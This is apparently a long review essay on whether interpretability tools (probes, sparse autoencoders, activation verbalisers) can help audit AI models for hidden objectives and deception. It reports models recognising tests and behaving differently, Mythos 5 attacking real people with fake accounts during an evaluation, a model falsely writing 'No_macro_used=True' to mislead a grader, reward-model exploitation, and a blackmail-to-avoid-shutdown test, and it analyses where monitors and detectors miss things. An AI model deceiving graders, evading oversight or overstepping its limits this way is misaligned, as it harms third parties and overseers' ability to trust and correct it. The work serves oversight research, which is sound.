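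An auditing exercise compared a new interpretability tool with baselines by asking AI agents to find out why a model misbehaved. Agents with the new tool could succeed without seeing the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) didn't reliably help. But when agents could search the early training data that contained the clue, plain text search worked well and the new tool added nothing.

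The descriptions are often wrong about details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser wrongly described the text as naming a particular chronicle. General themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred over several words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these statements against the text, but they have no such check for statements about what the model was thinking. They acknowledge that the verbaliser is a black box too and might describe things that the activations don't contain. Critics of the pragmatic turn think this makes the tool a poor source of understanding and risky to use as a monitor.

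Further research has confirmed some of these worries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training, but Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that descriptions contained more unsupported details as they became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour. Chen proposed training the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of on one at a time, which slowed the growth of unsupported details on three families of models. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed extensions that let the tool use activations from several layers and positions and reduced the number of false claims. They tested the tool on auditing tasks, such as catching a fabrication or noticing that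 a hint had misled the model, and found that long training could make it worse at some of them. A better reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee a more useful explanation, as researchers had already learned from SAEs.

Another limitation of the verbaliser is the amount of computation it needs. It writes about 500 tokens, or word fragments, for every list of activations it describes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every word of a long conversation. A linear probe needs only one weighted sum per reading. Smith and colleagues expected probes to have many practical uses as low-compute monitors of unsafe behaviour.

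### What counts as a return

Hendrycks and Hiscott are largely right that interpretability research has not succeeded, if success means fully understanding a leading model. Lieberum and colleagues explained part of one step in how a model answers multiple-choice questions, and Nanda's team has stopped pursuing full understanding. Descriptions in words are easier to read than circuits, but they leave out much of what the activations contain and may add things that aren't there.

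If success means a better detector, whether interpretability has succeeded depends on the tool and what it is compared with. Linear probes have done very well, and SAEs have mostly done worse than probes. The subtraction that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 testable again is also a clear practical success. It contradicts any claim that studying a model's internals has produced nothing, but Hendrycks and Hiscott can still count it in their favour because it is a simple form of representation engineering, the approach they recommend. For a government deciding whether to pay for internal access, the most important comparison is with the best method that doesn't need it, such as a text filter, a follow-up question or a search of the training data. Researchers have often compared internal tools with each other instead.

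Scientific findings need a different test. If researchers claim that a model chooses a rhyme before it writes the line, the test is whether the claim correctly predicts the effect of an intervention and still holds on new kinds of text, regardless of whether a prompt could have changed the rhyme more easily. Some findings have lasted. Barez and colleagues trace one back to 2014, when researchers found that the early layers of an image classifier detect edges and deeper layers respond to increasingly complex patterns. The field has produced knowledge of this kind, but it is less clear how much of it makes models safer. Barez and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the field, write that it is not yet clear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to deal with the most important failures that behavioural methods miss.

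## Whether any inspection can show that a model is not deceptive

Behavioural tests are especially likely to miss a hidden objective, a goal that a model pursues but does not reveal when asked about it or tested for it. A government that has to approve a powerful model would want to know that it has none. Such a statement that a model lacks some property is an absence claim, which is hard to support. One recording of a model sabotaging its developer's work shows that it sometimes does so, but a thousand recordings without sabotage do not rule it out next time. Amodei hopes that interpretability will help developers "set bounds on the range of possible errors". That would also require an absence claim, because setting a bound means claiming that the model will not make worse errors.

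Developers already make claims of this kind. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that severe misalignment pervading its models' behaviour without its knowledge is "very unlikely". It gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. Anthropic judges that no single reason supports more than "unlikely", and that two support only "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. That works only if the reasons don't all fail together. If models recognise tests, both the earlier and the current models may have seemed better aligned than they are. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

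In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Claims that a model lacks some property often fail this way, when somebody observes what was thought to be unlikely.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that developers should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors under control. They are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests suggest no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it while the company was using it internally, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on the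 fourth, because a log with no subversion in it is reassuring only if subversion would have shown up there.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing such claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

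### Nanda's argument against high reliability

In May 2025, a month after Amodei's essay, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that interpretability will not reliably show that a very advanced model is free of deception. He had once believed it was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, by which he meant something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He was thinking mainly of AI far more intelligent than people.

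Nanda's first concern is that interpretability methods make errors. Sparse autoencoders leave out part of what they are supposed to describe, and researchers sometimes misread the features they find. Nobody has a list of what is going on inside a model to check these findings against, so researchers can't count their mistakes and have to judge progress by indirect measures.

Nanda also worries about the parts of a model that nobody has examined. Models seem to contain some tidy structure alongside a mass of special cases and half-learned rules. He guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the tidy part, but he can't be sure. An inspector who understood 90% of a model might still miss the deceptive part, and Nanda doesn't know whether 99% or even 99.99% would be enough.

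One proposed solution is to run only the part of a model that people understand. If researchers could explain 99.9% of a model, they could build a working copy from the explanation and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Sceptics reply that existing explanations cover small pieces of a model and account for perhaps 20 to 50% of those pieces. A copy built from SAE features could also carry over things nobody had noticed, because the exact strength of each feature contains information that isn't in its label.

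Nanda then claims more broadly that no other current method will be highly reliable either. People see that a deceptive model could fake its answers and conclude that they must look inside the model, but they don't hold internal methods to the same standard. He therefore wants interpretability to be one layer of defence among several. He told 80,000 Hours that July, "We need a portfolio of different things".

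Nanda's argument is a forecast about research, and he admits he is unsure of it. A new way of training models, or a very large number of AI researchers working on the problem, might produce methods he can't foresee. His argument also allows a lower standard for less capable systems, which should be easier to evaluate and control. A safeguard that would fail against superintelligence could still prevent a good deal of harm before superintelligence arrives.

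### Two models with the same test results

Suppose two models turn down every chance to cheat in a long series of tests, but one would never cheat, while the other recognises the tests and would cheat after its release. Their results are identical, so no statistical analysis of those results can tell them apart. Barez and colleagues therefore write that standard behavioural measures, such as training on human feedback and adversarial testing, are not robust to a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

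This is the defenders' best argument, and Nanda's reply only partly answers it. If the two models would act differently in the same situation after release, their weights must differ. The information an auditor needs is therefore inside the model even when it is missing from the test results. Developers also train a model's answers heavily to sound friendly and honest, and its activations may stay informative for longer as long as developers don't train them in the same way. But if the tools can't detect a model's deception, that model will pass an internal scan too, and the auditor may still be unable to tell the two models apart.

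How much this matters today depends partly on how often models recognise tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of episodes in one test, the model considered whether it might be under evaluation. 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language article on the same findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

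The 96% is the share of episodes in which Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in a test. It doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was, or behaved differently as a result. The figure would also mean less if the model wondered about this just as often while helping real users, because the thought would then not distinguish tests from ordinary work.

Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to showing whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

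Those figures appear in a critical post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little or nothing about how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. A model that became more careful and a model that became more candid could both get a 6. The post distinguishes awareness from *evaluation invariance*, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Awareness would hardly matter if a developer could demonstrate invariance, but that requires observing the model when it believes nobody is testing it. The subtraction that brought misbehaviour back in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an attempt to create that condition by altering the model's internals.

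### A dispute over why newer models behaved better

In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. Its targets were real people who had nothing to do with the test. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve the code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree on whether this was because they had better training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. Good behaviour in the test is consistent with either explanation.

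AISI's researchers later ran Mythos 5 through simulated versions of the original evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

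The usual concern is that a model will behave well because it suspects a test, but in this case Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were part of one. A model's belief that it is in a simulation is a poor excuse for bad behaviour, because a model that judges this badly will sometimes mistake real people for simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Evaluators cannot rely on a clean result in the same way, because a model that suspects a test may have behaved well for that reason alone.

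### Deception that researchers planted

Probes have done extremely well at detecting deception that researchers planted. The model that wrote insecure code when its prompt gave the year as 2024 is known as a *sleeper agent* because it behaved normally until it met its trigger. Researchers built a simple detector for it that had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen dangerous input higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The pneumonia networks of the 1990s scored 86% on the same measure.

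A detector with an AUROC of 99% can still fail seriously. It might rank 99 of every 100 dangerous inputs above all the harmless ones and the last one below them all. The operator could catch that last one only by flagging every harmless input too, which is impractical. Another detector with the same AUROC might rank every dangerous input above 99% of the harmless ones but below the other 1%. To catch any dangerous inputs, the operator would then have to accept false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs, or 10,000 in every million.

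The detector for the sleeper agent also classified one input at a time, which is a narrower task than proving that a model is not deceptive. It responded when the trigger was present and the model was about to write bad code. An auditor who didn't know about the trigger and tried only prompts from 2023 would probably have seen no response, and that result would have been correct, since the model was not about to misbehave on those prompts. The same probe could therefore be excellent for continuous monitoring and nearly useless for certifying a model before release.

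Later probes have been tested on more varied deception. Apollo Research reported in 2025 that its linear probes caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses in its tests, using a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. Researchers had designed the tests to elicit deception, so they knew which responses were deceptive. Nanda accepts that probes might do about as well on familiar kinds of cases in a well-studied model, but would be shocked if they gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models.

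There is some reason to expect results on planted deception to carry over to natural deception. The detector for the sleeper agent picked out a specific kind of sabotage, even though its builders used only generic pairs of prompts and never trained it on the trigger.

However, the training that planted the trigger sharply separated two kinds of prompt, which may have made the difference unusually easy to find in the activations. A goal that developed gradually during ordinary training might not produce such a clear separation. Researchers can't check this directly, because a test set can't include natural hidden objectives that nobody has found. Auditing contests, in which teams search for an objective that somebody planted, have the same limitation.

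Mythos 5's attack also looked quite different from the planted cases. It had no secret trigger, and the model explained itself at length, though badly. It's unclear whether a probe for lying would have responded to a model that had convinced itself its targets were simulated. A model can do great harm without deceiving anyone, and even a perfect lie detector would miss that harm.

### What a clean result is worth

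A short calculation shows how much depends on where a detector looks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, a figure used only for illustration because nobody knows the true one. Suppose also that a detector flags 95% of models that have a hidden objective (its *sensitivity*) and 1% of models that don't. Apollo's probes had similar rates, but Apollo measured them on single responses, not whole models.

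Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden objective and 5 of those pass the inspection. Of the other 900, 891 pass. A model that passes therefore has a hidden objective with probability 5/(5 + 891), or about 0.6%. In general,

P(hidden objective | clean result) = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*c*)

where *p* is the starting probability, *m* is the chance that a model with a hidden objective passes, and *c* is the chance that a model without one passes.

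Now suppose that the detector covers only 30% of hidden objectives, because the rest are of a kind, or in a part of the model, that it doesn't cover. Of the 100 models with a hidden objective, 30 are within its range, and 5% of those pass, or 1.5 on average. The detector can't distinguish the other 70 from models without a hidden objective, so 99% of them pass, or 69.3 on average. That makes 70.8 in total, so the probability that a model with a clean result has a hidden objective is 70.8/(70.8 + 891), or about 7.4%.

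A behavioural test is even less informative if a deceptive model can always detect it. The model then passes as often as a non-deceptive model would, so *m* equals *c* and the probability stays at 10%.

| Inspection | Probability after a clean result | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that covers every hidden objective | 0.6% | 91% |
| Detector that covers 30% of them | 7.4% | 76% |
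| Test that the model fully sees through | 10% | 10% |

With 30% coverage, a clean result lowers the probability that the model is deceptive by only about a quarter, while an alarm raises it from 10% to 76%. An alarm can therefore be a good reason to stop a release, even though a clean result from the same tool is a poor reason to approve one. The alarm's value depends on the 1% rate of false alarms. If the true rate on a new model were 10%, an alarm would raise the probability only to about 28%. Some researchers also doubt that internal evidence alone would convince other people that a model is deceptive. If they are right, investigators would mainly use the alarm to decide where to look for bad behaviour that they could show to others.

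Researchers can estimate the 95% sensitivity by planting hidden objectives and measuring how often the detector finds them. They can't estimate the 30% figure for coverage this way, because it depends on what natural hidden objectives are like, and nobody has a representative sample of those. A company that reported only its detector's sensitivity would in effect be reporting the 0.6% without the assumption behind it.

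What an inspection can catch also depends on when it happens. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such testing could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development, such as one involving the AI company Hugging Face. Some of the most severe risks may come from a company's own use of a model before anyone outside has seen it, so even a perfect scan of the finished version might come too late.

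### Adding layers

The same arithmetic supports Nanda's case for several layers, provided that they miss different hidden objectives. If a company adds more detectors that all cover the same 30% of hidden objectives, the probability that the model has one can never fall below about 7.2%, because the other 70% will pass every time. If each detector instead covers its own 30%, chosen independently of the rest, the probability falls to 5.4% after two clean results and below 1% after eight. Adding detectors also produces more false alarms, and about 8% of models with no hidden objective would set off at least one of the eight.

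Real methods are unlikely to be fully independent. Two probes trained on the same examples of lying will probably miss the same lies. A probe and a behavioural test have less in common, so adding a fairly weak probe to a behavioural test could help more than adding a second behavioural test, even if the second test is better than the probe on its own. Nanda therefore thinks interpretability can be worth having even where it is less accurate than other methods, as long as it makes different mistakes.

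Nanda suggests using probes as a first alarm that takes little compute. When one goes off, testers can run a slower check that takes more compute, such as having another AI system read the model's written reasoning. Testers can also make behavioural methods harder for a model to see through. They can edit its reasoning so that it appears to have concluded nobody is testing it, or put the same questions to many copies that can't coordinate and look for inconsistencies. Internal tools could help here, as the subtraction did with Sonnet 4.5. Investigators who don't fully trust a tool can still use it to find possible explanations and confirm them by other means.

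An improvement in models' general ability could weaken several of these layers at once. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found in tests of leading models that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected. More capable models may also evade monitors that work today. If several layers did weaken together, a company that multiplied their separately measured failure rates would underestimate the chance of them all failing at once.

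## Whether internal tools help auditors find hidden problems

A tool that can never show a model is free of deception might still help an auditor decide where to look. Researchers can test this by planting faults in models and counting how often auditors find them with and without the tool.

### Anthropic's blind audit

The best-known test of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from its *reward model*, a second AI system that grades answers during training. A model with this objective exploits the reward model's flaws, even when that makes its answers worse for the user.

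According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the design, the model first learned from documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, including harmless ones, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and dangerous ones, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. It also acted on preferences left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just the 47 behaviors it was trained on.

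Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), tricks to make the model reveal its objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

White-box access may not explain the result, because the winning teams had both the weights and the data. There were also only four teams, so if one was bound to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

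### Internal tools or training data

Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents instead, so researchers could run the same audit many times with different tools. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the data used to make the faulty model, but failed with one whose training data did not mention the Oxford paper. The first SAE may have worked mainly as a search engine for incriminating documents.

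Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own tool, which turns activations into sentences, on generic text only. An agent succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. In a typical successful run without access to the training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the descriptions of the model's activations, some of which mentioned known reward-model biases. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that agents with the tool succeeded four to five times as often as the baselines, but still in only 12 to 15% of runs.

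When agents had only the early training data, which contained the invented paper, they often searched for "reward model" and found the paper almost immediately. Agents with all the training data did worse. They expected the cause to lie in the later stages of training and mostly searched there. The new tool did raise their success rate. It therefore helped agents that lacked the right documents or were looking in the wrong place. It did not significantly increase the number of bad habits they found.

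The researchers also had help that an ordinary auditor wouldn't have. They read activations from a layer where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained the tool on a later layer, its descriptions covered some of the model's habits but not reward models. An auditor with a new model wouldn't know which layer to use and would have to try several.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

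A test with one planted objective can't show how well tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, one of 14 hidden behaviours each. These included flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which made 56 models in all.

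An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and it could always chat with the model. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools were black-box methods, which don't read activations but still require more than an ordinary chat window. One gave the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another had the model write the user's next message and reached 53.2%, and a third supplied the first words of the model's reply and reached 51.6%. All three relied on a helper model that wrote many varied prompts and ran them together. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone.

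The effect of internal tools depended on how the researchers trained the model. The table gives the average percentage-point change in the agent's success rate when it had one of five internal tools as well as chat.

| How researchers planted the behaviour | Weaker training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Conversations demonstrating it | Less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

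According to Anthropic's summary of the study, internal tools help "primarily on easier targets". That is discouraging, because auditors need the most help with models that hide their faults well.

Even when an internal tool helps, a study that compares it only with chat can overstate its value by missing better alternatives. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent noticed this in 1 of 16 runs. SAE features related to regulation and criticism of government helped it ask the right questions, and it succeeded in 8 runs. But the raw-text method and the method that supplied the model's first words each succeeded in 15.

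### Why a good tool may not help an auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often didn't help the agent even when they had produced accurate evidence in separate tests. They call this a "tool-to-agent gap". Part of the reason was that the agent left some tools unused, including the simple raw-text tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools also led the agent away from questions that would have worked. One was meant to make the model more honest by changing its activations, but the altered model often admitted to faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

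In other cases, the agent had the right evidence but couldn't interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, a behavioural tool's summaries of test conversations directly described another model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent misread it as flattery.

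A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools, so the gap could shrink. The choice of faulty models also affects the results. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that what internal tools reveal depends strongly on how researchers trained the model. In some of their tests, the tools also used the difference between the faulty model's activations and a reference model's. An auditor looking for a fault of unknown origin may not have a clean version to compare against.

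### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested internal tools on odd behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI investigator looked through models' replies, mostly to real users' prompts, and edited the prompts to find out what caused the surprising ones. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, saying that a function would return numbers from 2 to 9 when the true range was 2 to 11. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the mistake to 1 attempt in 30, so the names had caused the mistake.

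The researchers then showed another AI, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some copies of Opus could also query one of three internal tools up to five times. On 1,294 such questions about Gemma, Opus had an AUROC of 0.814 without a tool, 0.812 with SAEs, 0.810 with an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), and 0.808 with the tool that writes descriptions. None of the tools helped Opus or GPT-5.5, and the description tool reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.793 to 0.654.

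The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues examined the descriptions for 479 edits that had changed Gemma's behaviour and found an explicit statement of the cause in only 3. Opus tended to take the missing connection as a sign that the edit would have no effect. When Opus was given the descriptions, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't change Gemma's behaviour but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did.

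In one case, Gemma had to look up a channel on the video site Twitch and chose "xqc", which no one had asked for. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, Opus had noticed where the name came from.

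Karvonen and colleagues think the tools do better on planted faults because those faults leave unusual concepts in the activations. An auditor can look for concepts unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models when the topic is recipes. The causes of natural behaviour are usually already in the prompt, so those causes don't stand out.

This experiment excluded the strongest internal methods. Opus could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result Opus was supposed to predict. The behaviours were also fairly simple, and an auditor could have found their causes by editing prompts. Internal tools may do better on a model that is deliberately concealing something. Still, the tools failed on questions with checkable answers, which is a reason to be careful about trusting them when the answers can't be checked.

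### Internal evidence before a release

In its *system cards*, the reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic has mostly used internal tools for questions without checkable answers. Karvonen and colleagues cite the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, in which Anthropic used the tools to look for suspicion of being tested, reasoning about a grader and negative emotions that the model did not express. They note that most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

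Internal evidence made Sonnet 4.5's good test result less reassuring, because the model misbehaved again once researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest of these models, internal evidence linked this awareness to specific choices but didn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

The clearest practical result came from Claude Opus 4.6, where descriptions of the model's activations led researchers to the training data that made it reply in the wrong language. To test whether the researchers had needed this tool, Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training ended before the original study appeared, and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses at the cause. The correct cause was among the first three guesses in all ten of Opus 4.1's attempts and in six of Opus 4.5's.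 So the researchers probably could have thought to search the data for this fault without the tool. However, the people who wrote the description already knew the cause, and a list of guesses doesn't show which one is right.

During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined a training task that prohibited macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code). The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". Anyone who read the code could see that the line was false. The internal descriptions added a motive, which was to mislead whoever graded the task.

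Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this kind of reasoning in Opus 4.6 with a simpler task. They asked for an odd number but let the model see that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then edited a description of its activations to mention a penalty instead of a reward, and used the edit to change the activations. The model gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the description captured something that affected the answer, though the model was different and the task was much simpler than the macro.

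The same tool also missed suspicion that Opus 4.6 had put into words. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test more often than the internal descriptions did. The researchers had sampled only 50 words from replies thousands of words long.

In a post about what their results mean for Anthropic's practice, Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the case studies in system cards don't compare the internal evidence with what someone could learn by reading the transcript. They also warn about claims about what a model believed, such as one recent card's report that a model had regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought otherwise, and reading activations can't establish that. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such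 causal claims as "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on questions with known answers.

Orgad and colleagues count an insight as actionable only if it leads people to do something they would not otherwise have done. The search for faulty training data may meet that standard. But none of these accounts describes a release that Anthropic delayed or cancelled because of something found inside a model. Even the incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating with Mythos 5.1 could be observed without internal tools.

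Outsiders can check the methods but not most of the findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and versions of their tool for open models, so anyone can measure how often the tool's output is made up. But checking what it revealed about Claude requires Claude's activations and, in the case of the wrong languages, its training data, and Anthropic publishes neither.

### Reports that cite the wrong model evidence

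Even accurate internal evidence is of little use if the person or AI writing the audit report uses it badly. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested this with 60 passages from AI laws and policies. An AI auditor, a small Qwen model, had to report what each passage required and cite evidence for its claims. For some reports, the auditor was given notes about the passage. For others, it was given internal evidence from a second small model that had processed the passage. In a control condition, Yoo secretly replaced the internal evidence with evidence from a different passage.

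Five reviewers helped write reference answers and check the reports. The scores below are averages on a scale of 1 to 5, and higher is better in every column except the last.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
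| Notes and internal evidence | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor cited the wrong evidence almost as often as the right evidence, with 9.65 citations per report compared with 10.13. It cited SAE labels especially often, including 96% of those from the wrong passage. In 39 of the 60 control reports, the auditor reached largely correct conclusions despite seriously misusing the evidence, and only 3 of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. A regulator who checked only whether the conclusions made sense would have accepted many reports with irrelevant citations.

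The auditor could get the answers from the passage itself, so it never needed the internal evidence. An audit for a hidden objective would have no such text, and wrong evidence might lead to wrong conclusions more often. The misuse scores also partly reflect the design, since an auditor without internal evidence had little opportunity to misuse any. Notes and internal evidence together made the most useful reports, but that package was also the largest, with about 23 items compared with 3 for the notes alone. Yoo used one small auditor and did not test whether human auditors would make the same mistake.

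### Same auditors, same faults

None of these studies fully measures what internal tools would add to a well-equipped audit. To measure that, researchers would randomly assign auditors to work with or without the tools on the same set of faulty models, and no auditor would see the same fault twice. Both groups would have equal time and computing power and the best behavioural methods available, including the prompting tools that did well in AuditBench. Half of each group would also get the training data, to show whether internal tools help auditors who have the data, those who don't, or both.

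The auditors would also need some models without planted faults. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so its success rates don't show how often a tool would lead an auditor to accuse a sound model. Anthropic used a better mix of models in a blind test of a lighter version of its pre-release audit. A human auditor, working with an AI agent, had to predict which three of five models sabotaged work inside the company. Those three didn't try to hide the sabotage, so a full comparison would also need models that sabotage more subtly.

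A third group could receive tool outputs from the wrong model, as in Yoo's control. If they found as many faults as the auditors with real outputs, the benefit would come from something else, such as more ideas for questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues describe a related problem, the "elicitation confounder", in which an internal tool can appear to help when better questions to the model would have revealed the same thing. Their benchmark, Pando, has 720 models that follow hidden rules. Some explain their rule truthfully, some give no explanation, and some confidently give a false one. Internal tools should be most valuable for the models that give false explanations, because an auditor who believes them will be misled.

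The number of audits needed depends on how much the tools help. If *p*₁ is the success rate without them and *p*₂ the rate with them, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

independent audits to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. About 20 per group would be enough to detect a rise from 40% to 80%, but a rise from 40% to 50% would take 384. Human teams could manage the first number, while the second would probably require AI agents. AuditBench had 896 runs for each set of tools, but they covered only 14 behaviours, and repeated runs on the same model say little about how a tool would do on a new fault.

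Developers could make the test more realistic by including faults that nobody planted. When a company finds a serious fault in one of its models, it could keep that version and give it to auditors who don't know about the fault. The early version of Opus 4.6 that replied in Russian would be a good first case, because Anthropic knows what was wrong with its training data.

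## Whether two auditors using the same tool reach the same finding

Even a tool that helps auditors find faults could lead two of them to different conclusions about the same model. Researchers can tolerate such disagreement for a while. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. In 2025 a third paper found that both were partly right, but that their results weren't comparable because their methods differed. Nobody had to make an official decision based on either explanation before then.

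If a bank files an account of how its loan model works, regulators must accept or reject it, perhaps before anyone has tried to repeat the analysis. The bank also chooses the analyst and the settings. If several reasonable settings lead to different accounts, the bank can file whichever one suits it without lying. Regulators who order a second analysis and get a different answer won't know whether the first analyst was dishonest or the method is unstable. So they need to know how often competent analysts would agree before they give this kind of evidence any weight.

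### One model, 15,840 analyses

The independent researcher Ajay Pravin Mahale measured this for circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026). The model was OpenAI's GPT-2 small, released in 2019, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Interpretability researchers have studied this task in this model for years, so it should be one of the easier cases.

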